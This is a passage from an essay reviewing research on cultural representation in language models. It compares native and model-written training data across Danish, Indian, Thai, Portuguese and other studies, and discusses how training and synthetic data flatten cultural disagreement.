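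In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Rida Qadri and colleagues argue that judging representation always involves interpretation. They therefore take a different view of disagreement between readers, which looks like a fault in all the measurements above. Their paper draws on workshops in South Asia where people discussed AI-generated images of their own cultures. They argue that evaluators should develop their criteria with the community and pay attention to how people reach their judgements, instead of scoring everything on a scale that researchers fixed beforehand.

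A thick evaluation of the stories in *TALES* would give each one to several readers from different positions, let them argue, and publish their disagreements and their reasons. One reader may call filter coffee a cliché while another drinks it every morning, and both responses would be worth recording. The first stage of *TALES* worked much like this, since participants' objections produced the categories. The main study then asked people to sort errors into those categories.

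This approach is too slow for filtering a million stories, and it wouldn't produce a simple ranking of models. A developer could still use it on a few hundred stories, then use the readers' comments to write instructions for faster checks. For example, the developer could instruct a judge to keep a story that readers from one caste or district find odd but readers from another recognise.

### Questions that locals find easy

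In *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026) advise researchers who need a score on how to write better questions. They object to tests that ask for encyclopedia facts, which every large model has seen, and to tests that invite clichés, such as what Greeks do on New Year's Day. They also criticise BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge in 16 countries, for reusing questions by translating them and changing the country's name, which led to a question about what Chinese people eat at Thanksgiving.

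Their own guidelines, which they wrote for Portugal but intend for any culture, include these rules:

- Ask the question as people would at home, without naming the country or using proper names that give it away.
- Ask about things that anyone who grew up and went to school there knows.
- Make sure that the answer would be different in Brazil and other Portuguese-speaking countries.
- Prefer questions that ChatGPT and similar models get wrong.
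- Avoid stereotypes, and allow only one short, factual answer.

Nine students aged 19 to 25 wrote candidate questions, and a separate team checked them, leaving 327. The guidelines give "Who was the first king?" as a suitable question. A Portuguese person knows which country it means, but a model has to assume one. The team tested each model with the question alone and again after an instruction to assume the context of Portuguese culture. Gervásio is a version of Llama with further training for Portuguese. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

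| Model | Question alone | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8 | 77.7 |
| Gervásio 70B | 39.8 | 60.9 |
| Llama 70B | 25.7 | 63.3 |

The instruction changed these three models' scores by less than two points on a comparison set the team built using BLEnD's method, largely because the questions already tended to specify the country.

Branco and colleagues conclude that their questions are better at separating models that specialise in a culture from those that don't. Without the instruction, Gervásio led Llama by 14 points, compared with under 2 points on the other set. With the instruction, Llama scored slightly higher than Gervásio. The extra training seems to have taught Gervásio to assume that it is in Portugal more than it taught it facts about the country. The questions are therefore a good test of whether a model assumes by default what a Portuguese speaker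 would. They are a weaker test of close knowledge of Portugal, because schoolbooks cover facts such as who the first king was.

Researchers could test close knowledge by keeping the rules about unnamed settings and neighbouring cultures but asking about things people learn by living somewhere. In the imaginary valley, "How much do you leave in the bowl?" would separate people who have eaten at the harvest supper from those who have only read about the stew. The single-answer rule would still exclude questions about what the mother's refill meant.

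### When readers believe a member wrote it

People from the valley could plausibly accept a model's story about the supper as one of their own if they read it under a local name. The *Fabula* paper cites a 2025 experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues in which models imitated particular authors after fine-tuning on their works. Judges with advanced training in creative writing approved of the results without knowing which texts a model had written. Imitating a published author is easier in one respect than writing for a valley, because the author's books supply the examples.

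If people in the valley approved of the story, that would be good evidence that it contains nothing they know to be false and leaves unsaid what a neighbour would leave unsaid. That may be most of what a developer wants from training data. But their approval, like passing the Imitation Game, wouldn't make the story testimony or show that the model can write a thousand varied stories.

The byline might also have affected readers' judgments. If a story by a neighbour never explains why the mother refilled the bowl, readers may see tact, but they may see an omission if they know that a model wrote it. Hiding the author therefore prevents prejudice against model-written text, though a false local name could lead readers to trust the text more than they should.

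An experiment could separate these effects by mixing members' stories with a model's and varying the labels. Some readers would see a story under a neighbour's name, some would see it labelled as a model's, and others would see no name. The researchers would then reveal who wrote each story and ask readers which judgements they want to take back. Readers might stop believing that a quarrel in a story happened but still say that quarrels in their community go like that. In that case, a developer could reasonably use the story if its label said that a model wrote it. Other readers might still object to the model's use of "we", as the Native Canadian writers objected to Anne Cameron's first-person books.

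## What models learn from synthetic and native data

Readers may reject a story that would still make useful training data, or accept one that would teach a model nothing new, so developers also need to test the model after training. If model-written text lacks something that members of the culture put into their own writing, a model trained on it should do worse with those members than one trained on their writing, at least on subjects where the missing part matters.

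### Danish text and translated instructions

Müller-Eberstein, Zhang and van der Goot (2025), in *DAKULTUR*, let Danes put their own questions to three models. Over two months, 63 people wrote prompts that called for an understanding of Danish culture, and accepted or rejected each answer. Five other Danish speakers checked that the prompts really depended on Denmark, which left 1,038 judged answers. People asked whether they could serve herring on French bread, how to ask a manager for a raise, and what to do with a 25-year-old who is single. (Danish tradition calls for covering them in cinnamon.)

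All three models were versions of Llama 2 7B, Meta's mostly English model of 2023. Two of them had extra training only on requests and answers that software had translated into Danish. The third, SnakModel, trained on ordinary Danish text first and on translated instructions afterwards. The table gives their scores on two existing tests and the percentage of answers that the Danes accepted:

| Model | Danish proverbs | Citizenship tests | Accepted by Danes |
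|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base, translated instructions | 49.1 | 58.5 | 13.9 |
| Llama 2 chat, translated instructions | 57.3 | 55.6 | 15.0 |
| SnakModel | 71.1 | 71.9 | 42.4 |

From the translated instructions alone, the models learned to reply in Danish but didn't learn much about Denmark. Their scores on proverbs rose by about ten points over the original models' scores, but their scores on the citizenship tests rose by less than one. Participants rejected answers because the content was wrong or incomplete, and almost never because of the Danish.

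SnakModel's advantage was larger for lifestyle and norms, such as what to take to a Danish beach, than for trivia, geography and politics. This is likely because English sources also cover Danish elections, while most writing about packing for a Danish beach is by Danes, in Danish. The result is some of the best evidence that members' text contains things outsiders' text lacks. Still, most of the prompts were direct requests for information, and participants avoided politically and morally charged subjects, so the study measures cultural knowledge much more than insider meaning.

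The SnakModel comparison is between native text and translation, not between native text and model-written Danish. A translated dataset contains the questions that English speakers ask. A capable model could have written thousands of items about Danish beaches and birthdays, but nobody tested how Llama 2 would have done after training on them. SnakModel had also seen more Danish than the other two models, so part of its lead may come from quantity. A fourth model, trained on the same amount of model-written Danish, would have helped to separate these explanations.

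### Indian models with American opinions

Companies and researchers have built regional models for the local languages of several countries, and often promote them as culturally aware. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) compared six models built for India with six global ones, including GPT-4o. Two members of the team also worked on the earlier experiment with AI writing suggestions.

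On the Inglehart–Welzel map, no model landed near India on both axes. When the prompt named no country, the average American was closer to India than any of the six Indian models was. Telling those models to answer as an average Indian moved them only about 6 percent closer. Daryani and colleagues got a much larger improvement by naming the country, so prompting may fail only with smaller, older models or with questions that require a single answer.

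The team also used 94 survey questions on which Indian and American opinion differ. It measured how far a model leaned towards either country with this formula, in which similarity compares two distributions of answers and runs from 0 to 1:

tilt = (similarity to Indians − similarity to Americans) ÷ (1 − similarity between Indians and Americans).

A model that answered exactly as Indians do would score 1, and one that answered exactly as Americans do would score −1. No model leaned significantly towards India under the ordinary prompt. Sarvam-M, the Indian model that had come closest to India on the map, scored about −0.22.

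One question was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. Among Indians, 53 percent called it somewhat or very good, compared with 17 percent of Americans. Sarvam-M gave 98 percent of its probability to "very bad", which only 63 percent of Americans chose. The model is more one-sided than either population, perhaps because developers train chatbots not to endorse authoritarian government. A negative answer therefore doesn't prove that a model has absorbed American opinion.

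The tests of everyday practice allow a more direct check on regional training, because four of the Indian models have a global counterpart built on the same base. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to questions about customs in each country, with the global model first:

| Global model → Indian model | Questions about India | Questions about the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Gajendra | 57 → 45 | 69 → 59 |
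| Llama 2 7B → Airavata | 57 → 52 | 69 → 70 |
| Gemma 7B → Aryabhatta | 50 → 53 | 82 → 74 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B → Sarvam-M | 81 → 79 | 92 → 87 |

Only Aryabhatta improved on the India questions, and its three-point gain amounts to one or two of the 46 questions. On Indian etiquette, Sarvam-M scored 35 percent and Mistral 61 percent. In one scene, a dinner guest passes the salt with only her left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful. Mistral judged this unacceptable, but Sarvam-M judged it acceptable.

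Some of these losses may have little to do with India. Agarwal and colleagues compared each Indian model with the chat version of its base model, but the Indian developers often started from the raw version. The Indian models may therefore be worse at following instructions, which would explain why Gajendra also did worse on American questions.

The team then repeated the writing experiment with 115 Indians. Essays written with Sarvam-M's suggestions were barely closer to unaided Indian writing than those written with GPT-4o's (0.575 versus 0.559, where 1 means identical). When one participant chose India's Independence Day as a favourite festival, Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue. If the prompt identified the user as Indian, the first food, festival or celebrity Sarvam-M suggested was always Indian, but it still described the food from a tourist's viewpoint, with phrases like "spices that tell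 a story".

Agarwal and colleagues suspect that training data explains why Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra leaned towards the United States. Their developers relied heavily on machine-translated English instructions, with only small amounts of native text, such as 6,000 Hindi WikiHow articles. This fits the Danish results. But Krutrim-2, which an Indian company apparently trained from scratch, also leaned towards the United States. Training data could still explain this if most of Krutrim-2's text came from abroad, but the researchers had no model trained mainly on Indians' own writing to test the explanation.

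Work on Japanese suggests the same. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) paired human-written requests with model-written answers. Training on these pairs taught models to follow instructions in a new language, but they still lacked knowledge specific to its culture. Fine-tuning can add some of this knowledge, as the Korean curriculum data did, but a model probably acquires most of it earlier, from large amounts of ordinary text. If so, replacing a few thousand synthetic examples with native ones during fine-tuning may change little, because neither set is large enough to supply the missing knowledge.

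### Where model-written data works

Synthetic data has done best on tasks where it hardly matters who is speaking. Anikina and colleagues trained a small multilingual model on 100 examples per category, using either real or model-written text, so the amounts were equal. The table gives the average scores across 11 languages, out of 100:

| Task | Real data | Best synthetic data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
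| Recognising what a user wants from an assistant | 92.8 | 87.7 | 5 |
| Identifying the topic of a sentence | 84.0 | 74.1 | 10 |
| Telling positive from negative opinions | 78.3 | 71.6 | 7 |

The 5-point gap that the team emphasises comes from requests to assistants. The gap also varied by language: with the best method, synthetic data scored about 3 points below real data in German and 11.5 points below in Welsh. For opinions in German, one method did better than the real data. For Azerbaijani and Welsh, adding synthetic examples stopped helping at around 50 or 60 per category, while adding real ones generally kept helping, perhaps because the synthetic examples became repetitive sooner.

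The model that generates the synthetic data also matters. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, results from human and synthetic data differed by no more than 2 percent when Gemma or Qwen models wrote the synthetic set. The "real" sentences in Anikina and colleagues' topic task were translated from English rather than originally written in the target language, so that comparison is weak evidence of what native writers contribute.

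In *Seed-Free Synthetic Data Generation Framework for Instruction-Tuning LLMs*, Pengpun, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2024) studied which properties make synthetic data useful in Thai. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, proposed topics and wrote questions, summaries and conversations about them, often from Wikipedia pages. For the cultural topics, the prompt told the model it was a native Thai person. The team made five datasets of 5,000 items that differed in fluency, variety and Thai content. They reduced fluency by translating text into English and back, and variety by using only ten topics or by paraphrasing the same items.

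Llama 3 8B trained on each dataset and answered questions that people had written. The scores measure how close its answers were in meaning to the reference answers, out of 100:

| Training data | Thai-specific questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three properties | 45.9 | 50.9 |
| Only fluent | 57.3 | 59.7 |
| Only Thai in content | 49.6 | 52.6 |
| Only varied | 48.2 | 49.5 |
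| All three | 69.5 | 73.2 |

The model trained on the full dataset scored slightly higher than the 68.8 and 72.2 of a model trained on a rival's 64,000 examples, most of them English or translated. But the rival's model scored much higher on measures that count shared words, partly because the new model wrote short answers. The comparison did not measure which model's answers Thai readers preferred.

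Pengpun and colleagues conclude that a good dataset needs fluency, variety and Thai content. Their results support this for fluency, but they never tested a fluent, varied dataset without Thai content, so we can't tell what the Thai content added. The full dataset raised the general score almost as much as the Thai-specific score, by 22 points compared with 24. The questions concern law, medicine and finance, so the Thai-specific knowledge they test is more likely to be a tax rule than the meaning of a funeral.

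*Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* comes closer to comparing training on a model's text with training on answers from members of the culture. GPT-4o turned web search results into about 1,000 training examples per culture. On true-or-false questions about five countries, a small model scored between 53 and 67 out of 100 when trained on these examples, and between 43 and 50 when trained instead on answers that people in those countries gave to the World Values Survey. But GPT-4o wrote its examples in the format of the test, and the survey data covered only 50 questions.

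### Learning from invented conversations

In *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) tried to teach models values through synthetic examples of behaviour. They had Llama 3.1 70B play both people in everyday scenes set in Britain, China, Germany, Mexico or Japan. A GPT-4 model discarded the poor conversations, leaving 509, all in English. A model also labelled the speaker's intention at each turn and whether the culture called for it. The researchers trained smaller models on the conversations and labels, then had them answer 44 survey questions about values and norms in the role of 1,000 real respondents per country.

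Llama 3.1 8B gained the most from training. It gave the same answer as the person it was playing 31.6 percent of the time before training and 39.7 percent afterwards. Qwen2.5 7B fell from 44.1 to 43.4 percent in English but still did better than the trained Llama.

Conversations about mathematics or cultural facts barely changed Llama's score, which stayed between 31.5 and 32.9 percent, so the larger change seems to have come from the social scenes. Facts alone also did little to change GPT-4o's outsider stance in *InsideOut*.

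However, Llama 3.1 70B wrote the social scenes from prompts that described each country's values, partly by its position on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which comes from the same survey as the test. The smaller models may therefore have learned a summary of the survey results, written as dialogue. That would still be a useful way to pass on values, but it wouldn't show that the dialogue resembles how people in these countries talk.

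One sample gives some reason to doubt that the synthetic data captures an insider's perspective. A 35-year-old security guard in a Chinese shopping mall offers to walk a 45-year-old tourist to the restroom, and the label attributes this to the respect that Chinese culture customarily shows an older person. A 45-year-old might not like being treated as an older person, and the label reads like an outsider's explanation of an ordinary offer of help. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the data may contain stereotypes and that nobody knows whether real conversations would work better.

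### The missing experiment

A brief search found no study that trains the same model on equal amounts of native-written and model-written text about a culture, then has members of that culture judge the results blind. Existing studies include only parts of this design. Anikina and colleagues matched the amounts but had no human judges. The Danish study had native judges but no model-written data. *WangchanThaiInstruct* (2025) tested training on a human-written Thai dataset, but again compared it with translations. CARE compared native speakers' rankings with automatic rankings but did not compare their writing with a model's. Pranida and colleagues used their native speakers' stories only for testing.

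*InstructLR* (2025), a project for the West African languages Zarma, Bambara and Fulfulde, shows that such judging is feasible even for languages with little digital text. Two native speakers per language compared models' answers to 500 prompts and preferred the project's model to the MT-Seed baseline 78 to 84 percent of the time. They rated fluency, correctness and relevance, but not whether an answer sounded as if someone who lived there had written it.

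Human judges are worth the expense because automatic tests can give different results. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a study of Basque, found that training on instructions in English, Basque or both raised models by nearly 100 points in a ranking based on people's preferences, but the benchmark scores didn't show the same pattern.

The missing experiment could reuse much of the Danish one. Danes and a model would answer the same few thousand requests about life in Denmark. Copies of one base model would train on the Danes' answers, the model-written answers or a mixture, and other Danes would judge the results blind. It would also make sense to compare datasets of equal cost, since a developer can buy many model-written answers for the price of one by a person.

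The three views predict different results. People who think only participants can write insider meanings should expect the model trained on Danes' answers to do better on norms and lifestyle, even if the generator improves. Those who think an outsider can learn to write them should expect that advantage to shrink with each new generator. If insiders are best used to supply or choose the material, the mixture should do nearly as well as the Danes' answers alone, at a much lower cost.

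### How training can erase disagreement

Judging answers one at a time would miss a further problem, which is that a model can become more accurate about a culture while losing its variety. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, measured both. They had models answer 31 survey questions in the role of real people from 14 countries, 80 per country, and compared answers with a similarity S. On a scale with k ordered options, two answers a and b have

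S = 1 − |a − b| ÷ (k − 1).

On other questions, S is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. Alignment is the average S between a person's real answer and a model's answer when it role-plays that person. Diversity is the average of 1 − S between a model's answers when it role-plays two people from different countries. Both run from 0 to 100 in the results.

Six small models then trained on the answers of 20 other people per country. Alignment rose in every model, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points, and diversity collapsed. The table also gives the share of answers that matched the most common human choice, and the average number of different options a model used per question:

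| Model | Diversity | Most common choice (%) | Options used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 → 5.7 | 40.9 → 47.6 | 2.5 → 1.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 → 10.0 | 40.8 → 57.7 | 2.1 → 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 → 3.9 | 41.6 → 56.5 | 2.3 → 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 → 5.1 | 40.6 → 55.6 | 2.7 → 1.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 → 10.0 | 38.5 → 52.3 | 2.4 → 1.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 → 5.7 | 40.2 → 54.8 | 2.6 → 1.2 |
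| Real people | 37.9 | 50.0 | 3.6 |

After training, five of the six models gave the most common answer more often than people do. On some questions they chose a middle option instead. For example, 54 percent of the real respondents said they trust people of another nationality "somewhat", but nearly every trained model always answered "not very much". Training also made the models worse at answering as one Nigerian respondent. A Qwen model's alignment for that person fell from 51.5 to 37.6.

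An accuracy score can reward this. Suppose 60 percent of people in the imaginary valley think the mother refilled the uncle's bowl as a peace offering, and 40 percent think it was a rebuke. A model that gives the two answers in those proportions will match a randomly chosen villager's answer 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that always outputs "peace offering" will match 60 percent of the time. A developer who compares the two only on agreement will choose the second model, which never mentions the rebuke.

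For people in the valley, though, the disagreement is part of what the refill means. The uncle had to eat without knowing whether his sister-in-law had forgiven him. A model that has learned only the majority's interpretation will write stories in which everyone in the family knows that the refill means forgiveness.

The training data in this experiment came from real people, so native data doesn't prevent flattening by itself. The form of the data may be part of the problem, since a survey answer is a single option with no reasons attached. Stories in which relatives argue might preserve more of the disagreement, but the study tested only survey answers. It also measured diversity between countries, not between neighbours, so applying its results to the valley is an inference. However, the models used few of the options, which suggests that they lost variety within countries too.

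Zhang and colleagues think the cause is how networks learn. In most of their tests, fewer than 10 percent of the units that were most active before training were still among the most active afterwards, and the total number in use didn't grow. They take this as a sign that training concentrates cultural information in a small part of the network, but say they haven't proved the cause. Another possibility is that a model still gives the minority answer some probability but seldom outputs it. Measuring those probabilities would show whether the model has lost the disagreement or just rarely expresses it.

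### When models train on other models' text

Flattening can build up if one model's output becomes training data for the next. This may happen without anyone planning it, because people publish model-written text on the web and developers collect web pages for pretraining.

Even a model that copies its training data faithfully can lose rare views by chance. Suppose 2 percent of families in the valley tell the story as a joke, and a model writes 50 stories, each with a 2 percent chance of being a joke. The chance that none is a joke is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 percent. If none is, a later model trained only on those stories will have no joking version to copy.

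Views held by many people can disappear too if each model exaggerates the majority view. Suppose that training squares the odds of the majority view each time. The share who see a peace offering would rise from 60 percent to 69 percent in the first model's stories, 84 percent in the second's and 96 percent in the third's. Real training doesn't follow such an exact rule, but Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that it can exaggerate the majority view. Synthetic stories are also likely to start out less varied than people's, as GPT-4's answers were when Wang and colleagues had it play members of American groups.

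Mistakes can spread in the same way. One of the Urdu stories that Adeeba and colleagues collected had a Muslim character cremated. In English, a few stories like that would be far outnumbered by millions of accounts of Muslim burials. In a language with little text, a single synthetic dataset could be larger than everything that members of the culture have published, and a later model might have few other descriptions of funerals to learn from.

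Filtering with an LLM judge may favor synthetic data over native data. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) tested Llama models as judges of summaries and found that they strongly preferred model-written summaries to human-written ones. If judges of stories have the same preference, a developer who mixes native and synthetic stories and keeps the highest-scoring ones will throw out too many of the native ones. Fine-tuning the judges on human-written data reduced the preference more than any other training did, and removed it completely in the smaller judge. A modest amount of native-speaker data could therefore be valuable for training the judge, even when a model writes all the stories.

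Developers can also keep adding new text by members and label synthetic text so that later projects can limit its share. Labelling is hard because members now write with models too. A developer who collected the essays that Indians wrote with GPT-4o's suggestions could easily have labelled them as native-speaker data. New text also has to come from people with different views of the same events. Once the rebuke has disappeared from the valley's synthetic stories, a later model could still learn of it from a few families who include it when they tell the story.
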